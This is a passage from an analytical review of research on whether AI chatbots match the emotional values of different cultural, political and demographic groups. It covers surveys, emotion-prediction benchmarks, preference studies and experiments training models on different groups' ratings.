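This is good evidence that the emotions in the models' tweets didn't match either party's, but weak evidence of misfit. Few people who tweet angrily about masks want an angry chatbot, and He and colleagues say that whether a model should match a group's emotions depends on its use. The comparison between liberals and conservatives is also a demanding baseline, because both were reacting to the same news on the same platform, whereas the models had only a topic and an instruction to write a tweet. The researchers argue that the classifier's errors matter little because it labels both the models' tweets and people's,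 but that holds only if it makes similar errors on both. It may not, because sarcasm, for example, is probably more common in people's tweets.

He and colleagues also tried steering models by asking them to write as a liberal or a conservative. Models with only pretraining hardly changed. Of the 12 models also trained to follow instructions, 8 came closer to the requested party on COVID-19, but they generally came closer to the other party as well, perhaps because any party label makes a model write more like political Twitter. Asking for a conservative helped more than asking for a liberal and brought back some of the missing negative emotions. Even so, nearly all the models stayed below the baseline, and on COVID-19 they remained closer to liberals even when writing as conservatives. Steering had less effect when the topic was abortion.

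### Answering a survey in a group's place

Questionnaires come closer to measuring emotional values than tweets do, because respondents report which emotions they would show to the people around them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave six models the survey on which Latin Americans and European Americans had answered differently about engaging emotions, such as closeness and guilt, and disengaging ones, such as pride and anger. In each prompt, they told the model to imagine being human and gave it a role, such as a White American who was born and lives in the United States. They then asked it to rate from 1 to 6 how strongly it would express one emotion in one situation. The prompts for the Mexican and Chilean roles were in Spanish.

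The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model that the paper names inconsistently. The researchers gave each model every prompt 190 times, because repeated batches of answers stopped differing significantly at about that number. This produced 164,160 answers, which they checked against eight patterns found among people.

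| Pattern among people | Models that matched it | No clear difference | Models that reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| European Americans express disengaging emotions more than engaging ones | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Among positive emotions, both groups express engaging ones more | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| That gap is wider among Latin Americans | 0 | 1 | 5 |
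| Among negative emotions, both groups express disengaging ones more | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| That gap is wider among European Americans | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both groups express positive emotions more than negative ones | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The models did well on what the two groups share and badly on how they differ. Three of the patterns hold for both groups, and the models matched them in 17 of 18 cases. Another three compare the groups with each other, and there the models matched people in only 4 of 18 cases and reversed the pattern in 9. (The paper's text also credits Qwen with the wider gap among European Americans, which its table marks as unclear.)

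One table in the paper labels anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging. The paper's text and appendix label them the other way around, as Salvador and colleagues did in the original survey. The discussion of the results also treats guilt as engaging, so the table probably swaps the labels by mistake. If the analysis used the table's labels, the two rows on negative emotions would be unreliable and the first two rows would be partly affected, but the rows on positive engaging emotions would not change.

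All six models got the European American pattern backwards, mainly because they rated closeness and friendliness highly in every role. This counts against the simple argument that a model fits whoever supplied most of its training data. European Americans are well represented in that data, yet the models misrepresented them more clearly than they did Mexicans or Chileans. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that preference training may be partly responsible, because it rewards warmth towards the user. If they are right, raters shaped these answers by rewarding the warmth they liked to receive, and the models carried that warmth into the role of an American, even though the survey asks about showing emotion rather than receiving it.

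When the situation was bad news about friends or family, four of the six models favored closeness and friendliness over pride and self-esteem more strongly in the Latin American roles than in the American one, which matches the pattern among the people surveyed. But the same four models reversed the human pattern for negative emotions. Their Latin American roles leaned further towards anger and frustration over guilt and shame, whereas among people, European Americans do.

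These counts record only the direction of a difference, and with 190 samples even a small difference can be statistically significant. To measure its size, Bhattacharyya and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of scale points that answers must move to turn one set of ratings into another. If half of a group answers 3 and half answers 5, and a model always answers 4, every answer must move one point, so the distance is 1. A comparison of averages would miss this gap, since both averages are 4. If the model always answered 1, the distance would be 3. The Jensen-Shannon distance would be the same for both models, because neither ever gives an answer that the group gives. It therefore suits a list of emotions better than a rating scale, where 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is.

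People's answers also varied much more than the models'. The researchers calculated an effective number of answers, which is 6 if all six ratings are equally common and 1 if every answer is the same. It was 4.94 for the Americans surveyed but averaged 2.79 for the models in the American role. For Mexicans and Chileans it was 5.26, compared with 3.30 and 3.23 for the models in those roles. The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.72 on average) than with people's (0.47).

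The lack of variety matters if researchers want to use models as stand-ins for survey participants. It is less clear that it matters to a chatbot's users. Marta and Ines need a chatbot that notices what each of them wants, not one that picks its condolences at random. Asking a model 190 times how "a white American" would behave doesn't test whether it can notice this.

### Predicting what people feel

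Other studies test whether models can tell what people feel, which a chatbot usually has to do before it can respond well. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents CEDAR, a benchmark built from situations that people in different cultures may read differently. White lanterns, for instance, suggest mourning in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive elsewhere. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to turn cultural facts and everyday dilemmas into short scenarios addressed to "you", and removed phrases that gave the emotion away. They then had the scenarios translated into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. At least five native speakers of each language chose among 14 emotions, and the majority's choice became the correct answer for that language.

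None of the 17 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did well. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 47.3 percent on the text scenarios and 41.1 percent on those with images. The Japanese results were particularly poor. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 29.6 percent on the Japanese text scenarios, where always answering "embarrassment", the most common correct answer, would have scored 28 percent. The models generally answered "sadness" or "embarrassment" to these scenarios about 20 percentage points less often than Japanese people did. In all the languages, they tended to predict agitated or excited states too often and quieter ones too rarely.

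Most models scored highest in English, including those from Chinese developers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 56.7 percent in English and 40.8 percent in Chinese, and the largest Qwen model scored 55.2 and 43.2 percent. Evidently, a model doesn't necessarily fit the people of the country where it was developed. Part of the gap may come from the answer key, since additional native speakers agreed with it less in Chinese than in English.

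These scores overstate how badly models read people in ordinary conversation. Before consulting native speakers, Dai and colleagues had three models predict the answers in each language, and they kept only scenarios for which the predictions differed between languages. This removed scenarios in which speakers of every language might have felt the same and the models might have predicted correctly. Native speakers also disagreed, and about four in five of the text scenarios had a second answer that the researchers considered valid. When they accepted either of the two most common answers, GPT-4o's score rose from 54 to 76 percent in English and from 40 to 58 percent in Chinese. The gap between the languages remained, but much of the apparent failure came from accepting only one answer.

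*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) avoids that problem by using the emotion reported by the person who lived through the event. The 5,250 events come from a 1990s survey in which students from 15 countries described times they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. The researchers gave each event, in English, to six models from 2024 and asked for the main emotion. They did this once for each country, telling the model that it was a person from that country.

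The assigned nationality hardly affected GPT-4o's accuracy, which averaged between 0.72 and 0.75 in every role. When the role matched the country an event came from, accuracy averaged 0.74, the same as the average over all roles. The main exception was China, where the Chinese role scored 0.67 on Chinese events, compared with an average of 0.62 across all roles. This suggests that telling a 2024 model where a user lives would not have made it much better at reading the user's feelings.

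The country an event came from mattered more. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 0.62 for Chinese events to 0.80 for those from Austria and Malawi. Some of the errors on Chinese events look cultural. One student reported anger that South Korea had won more gold medals than China, and another felt disgust at girls "dressed up like Americans". The models predicted joy for both events in every role. But GPT-4o was also more accurate on events from Malawi, Honduras and India than on those from the United States and Sweden, so it wasn't consistently better on events from Western countries. How fully students in each country described their experiences, and how well translators rendered them, could matter as much as culture.

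Models also misjudge people's emotions in tests that aren't about culture. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, found that models had difficulty predicting the emotions, spanning 251 labels, that Reddit users named in their own posts. The study did not compare groups of users. A low score for one population is therefore evidence of a misfit with that population in particular only if the same model scores higher for another on equally clear material.

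The best evidence of a good fit across groups comes from the UK. Shani-Narkiss, Fire and Tsur (2026), in *Sympathetic Framing*, asked a representative sample of 3,011 UK adults, and seven models, whether news headlines about conflicts evoked sympathy for a given side. The correlation between a model's answers and people's answers ranged from 0.4 for Mistral Large 2512 to 0.789 for GPT-5.2. The leading models broadly agreed with people of every age group, gender and level of education, and even with people who had different prior views of the conflict, though there were statistically significant differences between groups.

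This counts against the idea that models predict only the groups that resemble their raters, at least within one rich English-speaking country. It is also to be expected, given that group averages differ only modestly. However, a high correlation shows only that the model and the people tend to give the same headlines higher sympathy ratings. The model could still consistently predict more sympathy than older people, for example, say they feel.

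The British and CEDAR results come from very different material, so they don't necessarily conflict. Dai and colleagues selected scenarios because the answers seemed likely to vary by culture, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared groups within a single country. Neither study sampled what people tell chatbots, so neither measures how often a chatbot misreads members of different groups in everyday use.

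### How wording and format change the answers

Survey-style tests are useful only if a model's answers reflect something stable. Otherwise, developers and critics could get the result they wanted by rewording the question. To guard against this, He and colleagues used ten wordings for each type of prompt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues went further and repeated their survey under different conditions, with mixed results.

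Changing the language of the prompts had the largest effect. When the researchers gave the prompts for the Mexican and Chilean roles in English instead of Spanish, the models matched 13 of the 18 differences between Latin Americans and European Americans, up from 4. The models could evidently reproduce much of the contrast between the groups, but the lower Spanish score is more relevant to a Chilean who writes to a chatbot in Spanish. Dai and colleagues found a similar effect with Google's Gemma 3, which scored 30 percent on Japanese scenarios with images when prompted in Japanese, 39 percent in Arabic and 44 percent in English.

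Changing the answer format also changed the result for all six models. Instead of asking for a rating, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models choose which of two people, one Latin American and one European American, would express an emotion more strongly. Four models whose ratings had reversed the human pattern or shown no clear difference now matched it, with Latin Americans as the more expressive group. The other two, Mistral and Qwen, had matched the pattern in their ratings but now reversed it, and Qwen chose the Latin American only 2.4 percent of the time. A researcher who had used only one format would have reached a confident conclusion about each model that the other format contradicted.

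The European American result was more stable but weaker than the ratings suggest. When models in the American role had to choose between an engaging and a disengaging emotion, five of the six chose the engaging one more than half the time, but the OpenAI model and DeepSeek did so only about 55 percent of the time. Gemini, the sixth, chose it 45 percent of the time, which agrees with the human pattern.

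Making the models' answers more varied didn't make them more accurate. The researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, but most of the models barely changed. Qwen in the American role went from giving nearly the same answer every time to using much more of the scale, but its answers overall became less like people's. Its narrow range therefore hadn't caused the mismatch.

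These findings are a reason to prefer tests that are closer to real use, in which a person writes a message in her own language and the model replies. Surveying a model while it plays a Mexican reveals something about how it represents Mexicans, but a chatbot answering a Mexican user is not playing that role. The representation may influence its reply, or it may have no effect because training has given the model the same warm manner with everybody. None of these studies tested whether the representation affects replies.

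The results also go out of date quickly. The tweets came from models of 2023 or earlier, the 15-country comparison used models from 2024, and the survey and CEDAR used models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models in the British study, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2512, date from around December 2025, so the scores don't describe the chatbots of late 2026. More capable models may well make fewer of these errors, especially in reading emotions. But GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2512 came out at about the same time, yet their correlations with the same people's answers differed by almost 0.4, so release date alone is a poor guide to how well a model predicts a population.

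## What people from different groups say about AI emotional support

If a chatbot doesn't fit a population's emotional values, people in that population should be able to say so. Researchers have asked people in several countries whether they use chatbots for comfort, whether they trust them, and what they want from them. Fewer researchers have asked people to judge actual replies, and the largest study that did so dealt mostly with requests for information.

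### Use and trust in seven countries

For *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues surveyed 4,641 people in the United States, the UK, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands in November 2025. They asked whether people had used an AI chatbot for emotional support, defined broadly to include managing stress and personal reflection. The share of users ranged from 20 percent in France to 59 percent in the UK, with the United States at 31.5 percent.

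These percentages are not estimates for whole populations, because they depend on whom the survey company happened to reach. The researchers aimed for 200 people per country but ended up with 184 to 200 users in each, out of totals that ran from 312 in the UK to 940 in France. They apparently kept recruiting until they had enough users. In the UK, 45 percent of respondents were aged 25 to 34, compared with 12 percent in France. In that age group, 84 percent of British and 53 percent of French respondents were users. Among those 55 and over, about 7 percent were users in both countries, though in the UK that was only five people.

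Survey results also depend on how the question is worded and who is sampled. According to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, a George Mason University survey of 507 American adults in December 2025 found that 53.6 percent used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That is 22 percentage points higher than the American figure from a month earlier.

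Even accurate usage figures would be hard to interpret. A Dutch woman may avoid chatbots because their sympathy sounds wrong to her, or because she doesn't want to share private information with a company. Amat-Lefort and colleagues discuss stigma, access to care, privacy and the stilted language models can produce outside English. They suggest that Britons may use chatbots so much because therapy is stigmatized in the UK and the National Health Service has long waiting times. If so, high use would reflect a lack of alternatives more than a good fit with users' emotional values.

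Only users answered the questions about trust and benefits, so the ratings exclude anyone who stayed away because they expected a poor fit. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings for trust and privacy averaged 4.30 in the UK and 4.14 in the United States, but between 3.49 and 3.67 in the other five countries. This gap could mean that chatbots suit English speakers best, or that British and American respondents used the top of the scale more freely. The British users were also an unusual group, since 45 of the 184 had doctorates and 33 placed themselves on the highest of ten rungs of social status. Once the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, differences between countries accounted for only 4 to 6 percent of the remaining variation in ratings.

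Religious users gave chatbots higher ratings than non-religious users did, even after the adjustment for other characteristics. They might have been expected to be less satisfied, because developers' published tables of raters omit religion. Trust averaged 3.87 among Christians, 3.94 among Muslims and 3.54 among people with no religion, but there were only 83 Muslim users, all living in Western countries.

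Users can rate AI emotional support highly even if its replies don't suit their emotional values. The benefits they rated highest were round-the-clock availability (4.26), low cost (4.12) and being able to express feelings without fear of judgment (4.10). A user could agree with all three and still wish the chatbot would stop trying to cheer her up. If she has never had a more somber reply, she may not know she would prefer one.

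The survey also invited users to share the last message they had sent when seeking support. Of the 731 who did, 267 shared a message about wellbeing or relationships. The main topics were stress, conflict with partners, family care, loneliness and trauma, in similar proportions in every country. People in these countries seem to bring similar troubles to chatbots, so any misfit would have to be in the chatbots' answers.

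### What trust depends on

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring misfit in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, a second paper on the same 1,343 users. They developed a scale of perceived bias, which covers whether a chatbot makes prejudiced assumptions about a user's culture, religion, gender or sexuality, pushes a single view of wellbeing, or fails to acknowledge its cultural gaps. They then estimated how strongly trust was related to perceived bias and other qualities of the chatbot, and how strongly use was related to trust.

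In Italy and Spain, users who perceived more bias trusted the chatbot clearly less (coefficient −0.33). The coefficient was close to zero in the UK and the United States (−0.04) and in France, Germany and the Netherlands (0.03). These figures measure how closely perceived bias and trust are related, so a group could perceive a great deal of bias and still trust the chatbot for other reasons. The survey took place at a single point in time, so the link may arise because people who already distrust chatbots are quicker to see bias in them.

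Users' answers did not distinguish a humanlike manner from empathy. The link between this manner and trust was strongest in the UK and the United States (0.30), weaker in France, Germany and the Netherlands (0.14), and not statistically significant in Italy and Spain (0.04). A developer who tested a warm, chatty manner only on Americans would therefore probably overestimate how much it would lead Spanish users to trust the AI.

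Trust was also less closely linked to chatbot use in some groups. Among users over 45 and those without a college degree, trust had no significant link with how often they used a chatbot, while perceived benefits had a very strong one. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found a similar pattern among users of low social status, but they treat this result as exploratory. Frequent use by these groups is weak evidence that they feel well understood. Some may use a chatbot because it is free and available in the middle of the night.

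### Whether Americans think chatbots help

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to hurt or to help people who use them for support (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Each cell below gives the percentage who answered "hurt", then the percentage who answered "help".

| | Loneliness | Depression | Stress |
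|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43 / 16 | 39 / 14 | 31 / 19 |
| Hispanic | 35 / 23 | 31 / 22 | 28 / 26 |
| Black | 30 / 21 | 25 / 16 | 21 / 23 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 25 / 37 | 26 / 30 | 21 / 34 |

White adults, who made up most of Anthropic's raters in 2022, were the most negative, and Asian adults were the most positive. This is the reverse of what one might expect if people's opinions of chatbots depended mainly on how well the raters represented them. But Asian Americans are also more optimistic about AI in general, and the survey question was about the effect on "people who use them", not respondents' own conversations. Someone who likes how a chatbot comforts them may still believe that it makes lonely people lonelier.

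Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 49 percent said chatbots hurt lonely people more than they help. Among adults aged 65 and over, 32 percent said so and 40 percent weren't sure. Black adults were also often unsure, especially about depression (40 percent). Gore (2026), in *WIB Report*, describes research in which Black Americans turned to AI for mental health because of gaps in access to care, even though they feared it was racially biased.

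### What people ask for

The 1,500 participants in the PRISM dataset wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how it should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49 percent of answers. About 23 percent asked for friendliness, kindness or support, and 22 percent for politeness.

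Among the topics relevant to comfort, participants disagreed most sharply about whether an AI should seem human. Of the 229 people who raised this, 57 percent wanted it, 33 percent rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. One participant thought that "a false compassion would go a long way", while others wanted the AI to keep its distance or called humanlike behavior creepy. No single level of warmth would satisfy both groups. Some participants addressed this by separating what the AI should do by default from what it should do on request. Raters can't express that distinction when they only choose between two replies.

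Hardly anyone asked for religious or spiritual qualities, and nobody asked for help finding meaning in life. This doesn't show that few people want a prayer when a parent dies, because the question was about general rules for an AI, the answers averaged 40 words, and most participants were probably not thinking about grief. The coding is also only moderately reliable. Two people who coded the same answers reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The totals also combine all participants, so they measure disagreement among individuals rather than between populations.

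### Judging actual replies

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation run by the recruitment platform Prolific. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the United States, in groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and wrote to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities, including communication style.

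To separate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, the researchers gave each of the 28 models a general skill score and an adjustment for each group. For any two models, η is the difference in their skill plus the difference in their adjustments for that rater's groups, and ν sets how common ties are. The chances of each result are:

first model wins = e^η / Z, tie = ν / Z, second model wins = e^−η / Z, where Z = e^η + ν + e^−η

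If ν is 0.2 and η is 0.1, the first model wins 50 percent of the time and loses 41 percent. If the adjustments for older raters lower η by 0.2, to −0.1, the first model wins 41 percent of the time and loses 50 percent, so the two models swap ranks.

A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among Americans, Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first with people aged 18 to 34 and fifth with those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth with the same age groups. These differences make the near-absence of older people from the early rater pools look more serious. However, a shift of 2.8 places may reflect only a mild difference in taste, because a small change in preference can reorder models of similar quality, and many of the lower-ranked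 models were too close to tell apart.

HUMAINE is even less conclusive about comfort. About 72 percent of the conversations were requests for information, and only 10.5 percent were requests for personal advice. Participants didn't rate empathy, which Petrova and colleagues acknowledge may matter in some settings. The models date from 2025. Prolific also has a commercial interest in showing that representative samples matter.

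*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) studied emotional messages from simulated users. The researchers took 300 accounts of emotional events from the same 1990s survey that Turdubaeva and Lee used, and attached 315 profiles combining age, gender and cultural region. Four models, including GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-V3, replied to each account. Because the account stayed the same while the profile changed, the researchers could attribute differences between replies to the profile, which no survey of real users allows.

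An automatic scorer rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how much it expressed emotion, showed an understanding of the user's experience and explored feelings that the user hadn't mentioned. When the model was told only the user's culture, replies to people from "Confucian" cultures scored lower than those for any other profile. Some replies also relied on stereotypes. The words most typical of replies to Confucian profiles included "filial" and "piety", and those for Catholic Europe included "prayer" and "forgiveness". Such a model might well mention prayer to a user who says she is from Spain, whether or not she believes in God.

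Nobody from the cultures concerned judged these replies, and the scoring itself reflects particular emotional values. Replies score higher for drawing out unspoken feelings, although many Asians and Asian Americans prefer support that doesn't require them to disclose distress. A reply with a low score might suit a user in Seoul better than one with a high score. The study establishes that these models changed their manner when told who the user was, but users would have to judge whether the change was an improvement.

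### Comparisons with human replies

The best argument against a serious misfit is that people often rate AI replies at least as highly as human ones. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite *When ELIZA Meets Therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), in which a model's therapeutic replies were practically indistinguishable from those of professional therapists. Raters sometimes considered the model's replies closer to the core principles of psychotherapy. If chatbots can match professionals, it may seem a minor problem that they express warmth in an American way.

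But an average rating mostly reflects the largest group of raters. Suppose 80 percent of raters come from a group that prefers the AI's reply 70 percent of the time, and 20 percent come from a group that prefers it 40 percent of the time. Overall, raters prefer the AI's reply in 64 percent of all comparisons, even though the smaller group usually prefers the human reply. Only results broken down by group would show this. The principles of psychotherapy are also a professional standard, which mourners who would rather talk to an aunt or an imam may not share.

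The comparison also depends on who wrote the human replies. A chatbot might do better than a hurried stranger in every country but worse than a good friend in some of them. It could also be better than the available human help for everyone, yet fit Americans much more closely than Bangladeshis. Bangladeshis would then have reason to use it, though its developer should still improve it.

### A more decisive test

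A better study would have people from several populations judge replies to their own emotional messages without knowing where the replies came from. It might recruit in the United States, Germany, the Philippines and Bangladesh, with enough older people in each country to separate the effects of age and nationality. Participants would write in their own language about something troubling them. Each would receive a commercial chatbot's usual reply, a reply from a person in the same country, and several AI replies of equal length that differed in manner. One might be cheerful, another dwell on the sadness, and others offer religious comfort or practical help. Participants could also rate translated exchanges that others had agreed to share, so that every population judged the same replies.

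The researchers could measure, within each population, how far the rating of the usual reply falls below the rating of the manner that population likes best. This would be better than simply comparing average ratings between countries, because people use rating scales differently. If Germans rated the usual reply 3.6 and their favorite, a more somber one, 4.3, the shortfall would be 0.7. If Americans rated the usual reply 4.1 and their favorite 4.2, the shortfall would be 0.1, so the usual reply would fit Americans better by 0.6 points. To avoid mistaking a manner that scored well by chance for a favorite, the researchers should identify each population's favorite with half of the participants and measure the shortfall with the other half.

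Same-day ratings are not enough to show which replies help people, because people may prefer replies that don't. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2026) in which up to 79 percent of participants followed an AI's personal advice after a 20-minute session but were no better off two to three weeks later. A study of AI emotional support should therefore randomly assign each participant to one style of reply for several weeks and measure their wellbeing before and after.

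A study to test this would have to be large. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, the usual standard, requires about 175 people in each. Detecting an effect on wellbeing of 0.1 would require about 1,570 in each. If the shortfall were similarly small in every population, the case for misfit would be much weaker. If Germans preferred the somber replies and also recovered better with them, the case would be hard to dismiss. They might also prefer the somber replies but fare no better with them, in which case the usual chatbot would misfit their emotional values without failing their emotional needs.

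## Whether models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently

When a chatbot doesn't fit a population's emotional values, the cause may be the web text it learned from, its developer's principles or the instructions its raters received. Premise 3 is that the raters' backgrounds are at least part of the cause. To test this directly, researchers would train copies of one model on ratings from different groups, keep everything else the same and compare the replies.

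Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closest to testing whether models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five AI replies on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. One quality was emotional awareness, defined as a model's ability to "correctly identify and consider the user's emotions".

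All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from datasets meant to provoke or detect harmful output, so the replies had little to do with comfort. One prompt was a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid, and the reply said their upbringing made them that way. The researchers generated the replies with an "uncensored" model, which they sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. All participants rated replies drawn at random from the same pool of about 1,760, so differences between groups can't be due to different topics.

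Emotional awareness is also not quite an emotional value, since a reply can recognize someone's grief and still be unwelcome. Of the replies participants considered emotionally aware, they also rated about a fifth as toxic.

### How the groups' ratings differed

The table gives the researchers' odds ratio for each characteristic, with the others held constant. A ratio above 1 means the group named first was more likely to agree that a reply had the quality. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

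| Quality | Black vs White | Conservative vs liberal | Germany vs US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional awareness | 1.44* | 1.27* | 1.08 |
| Sensitivity and openness | 1.58* | 1.28* | 0.98 |
| Helpfulness | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Toxicity | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

According to the paper's abstract, Black participants rated replies 44 percent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27.9 percent higher than liberals did. The second figure is mistakenly taken from the conservatives' result for sensitivity. The text and appendix give 27 percent for emotional awareness. The version Ali and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 has the same mismatch.

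More importantly, these percentages describe odds, not ratings. Suppose a White rater has a 40 percent chance of agreeing that a reply is emotionally aware, which is odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 1.436 gives a comparable Black rater a 49 percent chance. If a liberal has a 40 percent chance, a comparable conservative has 46 percent. The gap between Black and White raters equals a Cohen's *d* of about 0.2 at most, which is smaller than the gap between European Americans and East Asians in how much they want excitement.

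Groups may also use rating scales differently. But Black raters didn't agree more often than White raters that the replies were toxic or stereotyped, as people who tend to agree with any statement would have. They also didn't find the replies significantly more helpful, so they weren't simply generous with praise. They may have been more lenient about warmth in particular, or they may have recognized something in the replies that White raters missed, but the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

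Country had no significant effect on any of the five qualities. For emotional awareness, the data are compatible with Germans' odds being anywhere from about 7 percent lower than Americans' to 25 percent higher, so a large difference is unlikely. Sympathy cards from the same two countries did differ in how much they dwelt on the negative. The findings needn't conflict, because Germans and Americans could agree on whether a reply noticed someone's grief but disagree about whether the reply should dwell on that grief. A comparison of two rich Western countries is weak evidence about raters in Manila or Dhaka.

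Some groups were too small for a null result to be strong evidence of no difference. Middle Eastern and North African participants had the same odds ratio for emotional awareness as Black participants, 1.44, but there were only 23 of them, so the difference was not significant. Only 46 participants were over 60.

### A separate model for each group

Ali and colleagues then used these ratings to train separate models with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of replies. The preferred reply in a pair, y⁺, is the one that participants rated higher on the quality in question, and y⁻ is the other. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

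loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where s(y) = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability before training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, s(y⁺) and s(y⁻) are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) to 1 by making the preferred reply relatively more likely, the loss falls to 0.31.

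The formula uses only the order of the two replies, so the model would learn the same thing if everyone in a group rated every reply one point higher. The exception is at the top of the scale, where replies that would otherwise get a 4 and a 5 would both get a 5, and their order would be lost.

The researchers trained separate models on emotional awareness ratings from liberals and conservatives, emotional awareness ratings from White and Black raters, and toxicity ratings from women and men. They repeated each comparison with seven small open models, using the same number of ratings from each group. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each new reply was emotionally aware. The table shows differences in the share of replies judged emotionally aware, with results from the paper's other experiments for scale.

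| Comparison | Difference in share judged emotionally aware |
|---|---|
| All raters' emotional-awareness ratings, compared with no training | 0.083 |
| All raters' toxicity ratings, compared with no training | 0.068 |
| DPO, compared with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.055 |
| Liberals' ratings, compared with conservatives' | 0.049 |
| White raters' ratings, compared with Black raters' | 0.046 |

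Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' produced about five more emotionally aware replies per hundred, by GPT-4o-mini's standard. That is more than half the gain from training on everyone's ratings. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models.

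A more capable model would presumably score better on many things, but a difference in capability doesn't seem to explain the gap between the models trained on White and Black raters' ratings. The model trained on White raters' ratings did better on a general-knowledge test in only three of the seven cases.

The other rows make the result less impressive. Training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness about as much as training on emotional-awareness ratings did, and the difference was not significant. The models may mostly have learned to write more decent replies. That is a large improvement for a model that insults women, but it has little to do with how to comfort a mourner. The choice of training method also mattered about as much as the choice of raters.

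### Whose standard the scores reflect

Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the replies, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. This may be because lenient raters give a model fewer clear contrasts to learn from, or because GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness is closer to that of White liberals.

Suppose one group considers a reply emotionally aware if it names the user's feeling, and another if it offers to do something about it. A judge that looks for named feelings would score the first group's model higher, even if each group preferred its own model. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85 percent of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini is a reasonable judge overall, but not that it is neutral between the groups.

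Telling the judge to rate as a member of each group probably wouldn't solve the problem. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested model judges on offensiveness, intimacy and politeness, with and without a rater's demographic profile. Adding the profile changed the judges' ratings, but on politeness it moved them in the group's actual direction for only 5 of 11 profiles, about as often as expected by chance.

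The missing step is for each group to compare the two models without knowing which is which. If Black raters preferred the model trained on Black raters' ratings and White raters preferred the other, each group would be better served by its own raters, as premise 3 requires. If both groups preferred the model trained on White raters' ratings, that model would be better for both groups, and Black users would be worse off switching to the other. The published scores are compatible with either outcome.

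The result may also depend on who happened to take part. The study had 138 Black participants with five replies each, so each side of that comparison had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. A different 138 Black participants might have produced a noticeably different model. The statistical tests don't capture this risk, because all seven models learned from the same people. The study also didn't compare models trained on two random halves of the White raters. If those models also differed by 0.046, ethnicity would have little to do with the result.

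### Keeping or removing disagreement

Participants rated the same reply differently in 85.3 percent of cases, so the researchers also tested ways of handling this disagreement, measuring only toxicity. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, and averaging the ratings for each reply reduced it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with a majority vote, 0.146 with one rating chosen per reply, and 0.039 with only the replies on which everyone agreed.

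The abstract's claim that preserving disagreement worked 53 percent better than majority voting comes from comparing 0.242 with 0.158. Part of the advantage may be due to having more data, since keeping every rating leaves about three times as many data points as keeping one verdict per reply, and requiring unanimity discards most replies. But averaging did much better than majority voting, even though both produce one verdict per reply. Unlike a majority vote, an average reflects how strongly people felt and how many dissented.

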